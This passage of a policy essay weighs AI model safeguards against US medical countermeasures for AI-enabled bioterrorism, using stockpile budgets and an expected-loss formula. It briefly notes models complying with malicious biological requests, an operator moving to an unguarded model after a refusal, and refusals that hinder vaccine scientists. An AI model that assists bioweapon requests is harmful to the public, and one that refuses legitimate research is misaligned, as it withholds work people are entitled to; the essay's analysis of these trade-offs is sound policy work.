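| Stockpile needs | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
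|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 BioShield products | 126 | 142 | 784 | 810 | 947 |
| Operations and sustainment | 504 | 400 | 550 | 541 | 624 |
| Total, including other products | 980 | 750 | 2,052 | 2,120 | 2,322 |

The 13 products would cost $2.8 billion over five years. Elsewhere in the same document, ASPR gives a figure of $854 million for moving and replacing products. This may be an annual figure, since it is close to the yearly costs after 2026.

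Congress gave the stockpile $1 billion for 2026. If its budget were still $1 billion in 2029, about $376 million would be left for products after operations and sustainment, compared with the $947 million needed for these 13 alone. At $1 billion a year, the stockpile would fall about $3.5 billion short of its estimated needs from 2027 to 2029, or $4.2 billion short at the $750 million a year that ASPR assumed. Even funding the full estimate would mostly maintain the current inventory and would not pay for all the additional doses needed to meet the government's requirements.

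### Appropriations and the lapsed law

Congress has recently provided more money for ASPR than the White House requested. For 2026 the president requested $2.83 billion for ASPR as a whole, and Congress provided $3.69 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. ASPR had received $3.64 billion in each of the two previous years.

For 2027 the president again proposed cuts to BARDA and BioShield. A bill that the U.S. House Appropriations Committee drafted in June 2026 would instead provide $1.06 billion for BARDA's development work, $880 million for BioShield and $1.06 billion for the stockpile. These amounts total $100 million more than in 2026. The bill would add $313 million for pandemic influenza and prohibit ASPR from buying Chinese companies' medical products unless there is no other source.

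The same bill would cut $237 million from the programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies, according to R&D World. The country could therefore have more vaccines and drugs but fewer hospitals ready to use them. The Senate committee has written its own version, so the House amounts are not final.

Congress has not yet renewed the wider preparedness law that lapsed in 2023 either. Trahan and Dunn's bill of 24 November 2026 covers countermeasure development, the stockpile, support for hospitals and local health departments, and congressional oversight, according to Trahan's office. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass it within weeks.

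The lapse has probably done less harm than uncertainty about the annual budgets. BioShield received an average of $820 million a year from 2022 to 2026, more than the $710 million a year that Congress authorised in 2019. Renewing the law would give agencies and companies clearer rules but would not guarantee funding.

### Whether unused insurance is wasted

ASPR defends BioShield as insurance. It hopes no emergency will happen, but says the purchases mean that "these products will be available if needed". A vaccine that expires unused may still have been worth buying, just as fire insurance is not wasted when a house never burns down.

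The principle is right, but whether a purchase is worthwhile depends on the risk and on how much harm the product would prevent. Suppose the government spends $850 million a year, BioShield's 2026 budget, to protect against an attack that would kill 100,000 Americans, and values each life saved at $10 million. If the products would prevent half the deaths, the spending breaks even when the chance of such an attack is 0.17 per cent a year. If they would prevent only one death in 20, because they match the pathogen poorly or arrive late, the break-even chance rises to 1.7 per cent a year.

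The median forecaster put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people anywhere in the world at 0.3 per cent for 2028. At that risk, the products would be worth buying in the first case but not in the second. Including the stockpile's $1 billion a year would roughly double both break-even figures. But the calculation leaves out illness, economic damage, larger attacks and the products' use in natural outbreaks, all of which make the purchases more valuable.

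The insurance argument therefore supports having a programme, but it cannot justify every purchase, because it applies equally to a useful vaccine and to a drug that does not work. It also assumes that the stockpile will supply what is needed in an emergency, which it largely failed to do for respirators in 2020 and for mpox vaccine in the first months of the 2022 outbreak. Supporters could add that a well-known stockpile discourages attackers, but nobody can tell how many attacks it has prevented.

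Officials can test much of the system without waiting for an attack. BARDA wants to fund yearly production runs, which would add doses to the stockpile and show whether manufacturers can respond quickly. Inspectors could also choose a stockpiled product without warning, count the unexpired doses, check their potency and time a delivery to several hospitals. Such an inspection would have revealed the shortage of Jynneos before the mpox outbreak.

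## How to divide the effort between model safeguards and countermeasures

Safeguards reduce the number of attacks, and countermeasures reduce the harm each attack does. A short formula lets us compare the two. It leaves out a great deal, but it shows which facts the decision depends on.

### A model of expected loss

Let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack without AI, and *d* the chance that AI adds. A share *g* of the added attacks would rely on models with safeguards, and the safeguards stop a share *e* of those. An attack does harm *L* if there are no countermeasures, and countermeasures prevent a share *h* of that harm. Then:

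expected yearly loss = (p + d(1 − g·e)) · L(1 − h)

The first survey of forecasters gives 0.3 per cent for p, and 1.2 per cent for d if AI that matches top virologists raises the yearly risk to 1.5 per cent. Nobody has measured e or h, so the values used here, 0.8 for e and 0.3 for h, are only illustrations. If g is 0.6, safeguards stop 48 per cent of the added attacks. The chance of an attack is then 0.924 per cent a year, and the expected yearly loss after countermeasures is 0.647 per cent of L.

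| Expected yearly loss, as a share of L | g = 0.6 | g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.647% | 0.916% |
| Safeguards stop 90% instead of 80% | 0.596% | 0.899% |
| Countermeasures prevent 40% instead of 30% | 0.554% | 0.785% |

In both columns, making countermeasures ten points more effective does more good than making safeguards ten points more effective, because countermeasures apply to every attack. The benefit is a little under twice as large when g is 0.6, and almost eight times as large when g is 0.2. With these figures, improving safeguards does more good only if more than about 83 per cent of the added attacks would go through guarded models.

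The fall in g matters more than either improvement. It raises the expected loss by 0.27 per cent of L, and one capable open-weight model could cause that fall. People refused by a guarded model may also switch to an unguarded one, as the operator in Anthropic's chikungunya case did, so g has to be based on the model people end up using.

The result does not depend on the high estimate of d. In the second survey, the median forecast was 0.2 per cent after the bench trial, and 0.7 per cent if a future trial found large uplift. These forecasts give a p of 0.2 and a d of 0.5. With those values and a g of 0.6, countermeasures still do about twice as much good per point as safeguards.

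Stricter safeguards could also weaken countermeasures by making models refuse requests from the scientists who develop them. When g is 0.6, the benefit of raising e from 0.8 to 0.9 disappears if h falls from 30 to 24 per cent. When g is 0.2, it disappears if h falls by little more than one percentage point. Nobody has shown that refusals have delayed a vaccine, but a shorter delay would cancel the benefit if more attackers used unguarded models.

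The formula measures the benefit of each point, but a point of safeguards and a point of countermeasures may have very different prices. With the earlier assumptions of 100,000 deaths and $10 million for each life, L is $1 trillion. When g is 0.6, ten points of safeguards are worth about $500 million a year and ten points of countermeasures about $920 million. If the safeguards cost $100 million and the countermeasures $1 billion, only the safeguards are worth buying. When g is 0.2, the safeguards are worth about $170 million and the countermeasures about $1.3 billion, so both are worth buying. The real prices are unknown, and a government can spend a lot on countermeasures without raising h much, as happened with the Baltimore factory.

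Natural outbreaks strengthen the case for countermeasures. If an equally harmful natural epidemic occurred once every 50 years on average, and the same products worked against it, raising h by ten points would save 0.29 per cent of L a year instead of 0.09. This added benefit applies much more to respirators and fast vaccine production than to a drug for a virus that no longer circulates.

Repeated attacks could favour prevention, because an attacker who isn't caught can try again, and less of the stockpile would be left for a second outbreak. The formula also treats every attack as equally harmful, although AI might make some attacks worse as well as more frequent. The forecasters were predicting epidemics in a world that already has some defences, so applying e and h to their figures counts part of the protection twice. The losses in the table are therefore probably too low, though the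 comparison between the rows is more reliable.

### Prevention, mitigation and who contributes

Economists have studied the same choice in household insurance. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) distinguishes spending on self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from spending on self-insurance, which lowers its size.

The distinction between lowering the chance of a loss and limiting its damage matters to anyone who gives a large loss more weight than its expected value. Suppose a household has $100,000 and faces a 1 per cent chance of a fire that would destroy half of it. For $100, it can halve either the chance of a fire or the damage. Both options cut the expected loss from $500 to $250. But if a fire happens anyway, the household has $49,900 left if it paid to lower the chance and $74,900 if it paid to limit the damage,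 so a cautious household should limit the damage.

A government that mainly wants to avoid a disaster the country would struggle to recover from should therefore give countermeasures more weight than the formula does. This holds only if the countermeasures work in the worst cases, where a vaccine against a known virus might fail.

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer asked how individual contributions combine into a public good. On a low-lying island where each family maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. When several people shoot at an incoming missile, one good shot protects them all.

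An attacker can choose the most permissive model, so stricter refusals at one company achieve little while an equally capable model will answer. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reported that Chinese models complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American ones. Stricter refusals at one company can still help, because a permissive model is useful to an attacker only if it is capable enough, and some people give up after one refusal. But because attackers can switch models, a minimum standard for all companies protects better than excellent safeguards at one.

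Vaccine development can succeed even if most attempts fail. In 2020, two successful vaccines were enough to start vaccinating Americans, even though other candidates in the portfolio failed. The United States can fund a vaccine without anyone else's agreement, though each country is tempted to wait for another to do it. Manufacturing, by contrast, depends on the combined output of all factories, since every dose counts. Detection is limited by the testing capacity of the country where an outbreak starts, so a government that funds vaccine research but neglects testing abroad may still learn about the outbreak too late.

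### How fast each side moves

Safeguards also gain time, which the formula does not include. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by "at most a few months". They count hosted models that anyone can use as well as open-weight ones. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic gave a similar figure for Chinese developers who use *distillation*, or training a model on a better model's answers.

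Most biological defences take much longer:

| Defence | Time needed |
|---|---|
| First COVID-19 vaccine, from genetic sequence to authorization | 11 months |
| Revised US rules on DNA orders, from the president's order to full effect | 29 months |
| Typical passage of a drug through regulators | 7 to 8 years |
| Jynneos, from first BioShield contract to approval | 12 years |

The figure for a typical drug comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks faster approvals could help with biodefence.

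If unguarded models will become dangerous in a year and a new defence needs 18 months, delaying the models' release by six months would close the gap. If the defence needs eight years, the same delay would shorten the gap only from seven years to six and a half. Toner's adaptation buffer is therefore most useful for defences that are nearly ready or that governments can buy, such as respirators.

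An epidemic grows faster than any of these programmes can respond. If cases double every week, 100 cases become about two million in 100 days. If masks, cleaner air and isolation slow the doubling to once every three weeks, the same 100 cases become about 2,700. Real epidemics do not grow at a constant rate, but without such measures, even a vaccine that meets the 100-day target could arrive after millions of infections.

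### The case for safeguards first

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei favours relying on safeguards mainly because biological defence is slow. He argues that the people able to start an epidemic have mostly been educated professionals with a lot to lose, who seldom want to, but that AI could give that ability to a disturbed or angry person who lacks the training. He agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that biology favours the attacker. He supports work on vaccines, protective equipment, air cleaning and early detection, but concludes that until technology shifts the balance, "preventative safeguards will be our main line of defense".

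In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei said that defence against a pandemic virus would take years even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed. That is too pessimistic about the United States, where half of adults were fully vaccinated within a year and a half. It fits poorer countries better, since they waited longer for vaccines. By then, the virus had already killed a great many people in rich and poor countries alike.

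In the formula's terms, Amodei thinks h is low. A low h does not by itself favour safeguards, because each extra percentage point prevents the same amount of harm whether h starts at 10 per cent or 50. His argument holds only if raising h is also expensive or impossible. That may be true for a new vaccine. But the government let a working stockpile of respirators run down, so h is low partly because of neglect that money could correct.

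Amodei accepts that open-weight models are another difficulty for a strategy based on safeguards, but he says Anthropic has never advocated banning them. He points out that barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would not stop attackers. He wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, including Chinese ones. *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the government should be able to block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on this narrow issue because a biological attack would threaten it too.

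Such a rule would keep g high as long as every capable developer obeyed it. A developer outside the agreement could undo that effect with one release, and, as Toner argues, the number of capable developers grows as training becomes cheaper. Anthropic would also gain commercially if testing kept some free competitors off the market. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to give the decision to an independent body.

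Amodei thinks the best objection is that very few violent people may want to use a disease, which can infect the attacker and is hard to aim, or have the patience for months of work. If so, d is small and safeguards prevent fewer attacks than he expects. He replies that motives change and that a single attack would be enough. That reply also supports countermeasures, which do not depend on predicting anyone's motives.

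In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed that developers slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He is mainly concerned there with losing control of AI, but the extra time could also help biological defenders if someone paid for the work. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and tests. That is largely true for a novice using a hosted model, but much less so for an expert using public design tools.

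### The case for resilience first

Before Toner, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made much the same argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They group measures into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. Their detailed examples concern elections, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so the paper offers a framework that can be applied to biological threats but no evidence about any particular countermeasure against them.

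Kapoor and Narayanan go further in arguing against restrictions. Like Toner, they think AI lacks the physical bottleneck that makes nuclear controls workable. To keep AI capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then hosted ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan also object that such controls burden companies that have harmed nobody. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later relaxed the restrictions, and the same technology now protects online banking.

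They do not oppose every measure aimed at developers. They write that a voluntary test before release can give defenders time to prepare, which is close to Toner's view. But if restrictions gain only a few months, they want governments to put most of their effort into what happens afterwards.

Their best historical example is cybersecurity. Automated tools for finding software flaws have long been freely available, yet defenders made good use of them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The example is less reassuring for biology, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Amodei is also more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks than against disease.

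Most of the biological measures that Kapoor and Narayanan list are ways to prevent attacks, as model safeguards are, rather than countermeasures. They want better screening of DNA orders, control of access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps by trying to misuse AI. These measures work whichever AI model the attacker used, or if the attacker used none. A choice only between refusals and vaccines would leave them out. If they stopped one attack in ten, then from the starting points in the table, the expected loss would fall to 0.582 per cent of L when g is 0.6, and to 0.824 per cent when g is 0.2. Both figures are lower than those for ten more points of safeguards, but higher than those for ten more points of countermeasures.

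The harder objection is that resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate for years, which the American government often does badly. The record of BioShield and the stockpile supports that view, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede the point. They reply that a country that neglects resilience will eventually be forced into harsher and less effective controls. This is a good argument for improving government, but officials can't use it to decide what to do in the meantime. Until government improves, removing a working classifier on the promise of a better stockpile would be reckless.

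### Design tools that safeguards miss

Jason Kaelber also puts pandemic defence first, because the most important biological design tools are not chatbots. He writes that about one in a thousand designs for proteins that bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. With these tools, a small team can now make progress that would once have taken too many failed experiments. Kaelber expects the tools to produce cures before they cause harm, and thinks any restriction should take those benefits into account.

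An article in Lawfare adds that nobody can reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous without testing it in a laboratory. Filters on the output of protein design tools therefore cannot offer much protection, and the article argues that the United States should be able to respond faster than a threat can spread. The article may underrate DNA screening, which can still catch designs that resemble known threats.

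The strength of this argument depends on the attacker. Experts can use design tools without a chatbot or an agent, so g is lower for them than for novices. There are far more novices, but an expert is more likely to succeed and could do more harm. Safeguards and countermeasures therefore protect partly against different people, and neither survey estimated the risk from each group separately.

### Defence in layers

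Many specialists favor combining safeguards and countermeasures over choosing between them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that no single measure can deal with threats this varied (CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*). The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls this layered approach "defence-in-depth". *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND recommended nine measures in August, including limits on access to risky tools and data, control of materials, detection of misuse and deterrence.

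If three layers of protection each stop half of all attacks and fail independently, only one attack in eight gets through. But attackers differ in skill, and one who gets past the first layer is more likely than average to get past the next. A layer can also be nominally in place but stop very little. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled a test order for dangerous material.

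RAND also treats public health preparedness as deterrence, as does *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. An attacker who expects an outbreak to be contained quickly has less reason to start one. The Harvard report also has a chapter on attribution, or working out who was responsible, since the prospect of punishment may deter attackers too. If preparedness does deter attackers, countermeasures lower p and d as well as the harm, and the formula undervalues them. Deterrence is more plausible for a government, which weighs the consequences and fears retaliation, than for a lone attacker who wants attention or expects to die.

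The layered position's weakness is that it can justify any item on the list, so it gives no guidance to a Congress that provides half of what its agencies say they need. The formula suggests an order, at least for the next dollar. Cheap safeguards on the most capable hosted models come first because they protect against the most numerous attackers. DNA screening, also cheap, ranks almost as high for the same reason. After that, more of the money should go to defences that work against many diseases, and that share should grow as unguarded models improve.

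### Who pays

Amodei put the cost of classifiers at close to 5 per cent of what Anthropic spends on running some of its models. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion a year on running its models would spend $500 million on classifiers, although newer ones need far less computing. Refusals also hinder scientists' work, and budgets don't include that harm.

BARDA's development funds, BioShield and the stockpile received a combined $2.9 billion in taxpayer money for 2026. The cost of a classifier grows with use of the model, whereas the cost of a stockpile grows with the number of people and diseases the government covers. A stockpile also keeps costing money when nobody uses it.

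Neither those who pay for safeguards nor those who pay for countermeasures receive the full benefit of their spending. A company that removes its classifiers saves money at once, while the added risk falls on everyone. Amodei compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping its safeguards, but all are worse off if everyone does. He adds that nothing requires a company to keep them. A legal minimum for safeguards would solve this among companies that obey the same law, and could cost the public little.

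Some people want developers to help pay for biological defence too. In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up whose founders argue that defensive work should grow in step with AI. That is about 0.5% of the three federal budgets for 2026. OpenAI has also worked with the government on Rosalind, a version of its GPT model for biodefence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarises an August 2026 investigation by *The Washington Post*.

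A compulsory levy would raise more. It can be justified in the same way as charging polluters, since developers profit from a product that adds to a risk other people bear. The formula could also help set the charge. When g is 0.6, AI accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining chance of an attack, so developers might pay for two-thirds of the countermeasures and taxpayers for the rest. A flat tax on revenue would give a company no reason to improve its safeguards, so the charge should fall for companies that pass independent tests.

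The practical objections to a levy are serious. Nobody can measure one company's contribution to d accurately enough to set the amount it owes. A group that publishes a model free of charge may have no revenue to tax, and foreign developers could refuse to pay. Congress might also cut its own spending by as much as the levy raised, leaving the country no better prepared. Paying the levy into a fund that Congress could not easily divert would reduce that danger, but BioShield's original ten-year fund was also supposed to be secure.

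The Harvard report discusses another option, liability, in an appendix. If courts could make a developer pay for an attack that its model assisted, the developer would have a reason to prevent one. But an epidemic could cost far more than any company owns, and investigators might never establish which model the attacker used. Compulsory insurance would partly solve the first problem, since an insurer would want to inspect the developer's safeguards before setting a premium.

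### What the US government did in 2026

Federal policy on AI developers remained mostly voluntary. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary testing of new models. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links the order to alarm about Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws in software, and quotes a clause that bars using the order to create mandatory licensing. The order's first tasks were also about cybersecurity, with a 30-day deadline for protecting defence and national security computer systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

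In July the White House stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, including projects that began as computer designs if the scientists plan to make the organism. Purely computational work can continue, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves what the policy calls an "entity of concern". The White House science office will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology (Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). Drawing the line at physical work spares a great deal of useful research but leaves design tools without new limits. Like the November rules on DNA orders, the policy binds only people who receive federal money.

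On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It asks the companies for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord could raise the minimum standard if all six companies kept to it, but it does not cover other developers.

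The government was meanwhile rebuilding staff it had cut. The *Jerusalem Post* reports that the White House had about 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, and at times under Trump had nobody working on it full time. The administration also closed the White House pandemic office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after the Ebola outbreak began. A White House official told the *Post* that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" and that it had been developing policy for over a year. In September, Department of Homeland Security officials said new technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

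Outside advisers mostly recommended more of every kind of defense. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) called for investment in model safeguards, countermeasures, disease surveillance and attribution. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) emphasized restoring White House capacity and updating national strategies. This would cost little compared with a vaccine factory, and someone has to decide between the competing requests.

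Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, proposes a way to make such decisions before a crisis. In 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the signal to alert the president. Hospital data showed no unusual rise, so they waited. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, wants similar triggers for AI, each with an action attached:

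- If someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert, independent testers should examine models before release.
- If someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory, design tools should carry watermarks that investigators can trace.
- If AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, the government should expand screening at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

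Triggers would help in dividing the effort because the right division depends on d and g, which are both changing. If the Active Site trial were repeated and many more novices succeeded with AI, that would be evidence that d had risen. An open-weight model that matched the best hosted models in biology would be evidence that g had fallen.

A trigger for action is useful only if the action can follow quickly. A developer can tighten an existing classifier within days, and Congress could approve an emergency fund in advance. New DNA rules and vaccine factories take years, so waiting for proof before starting on them would use up the time the warning was supposed to provide.
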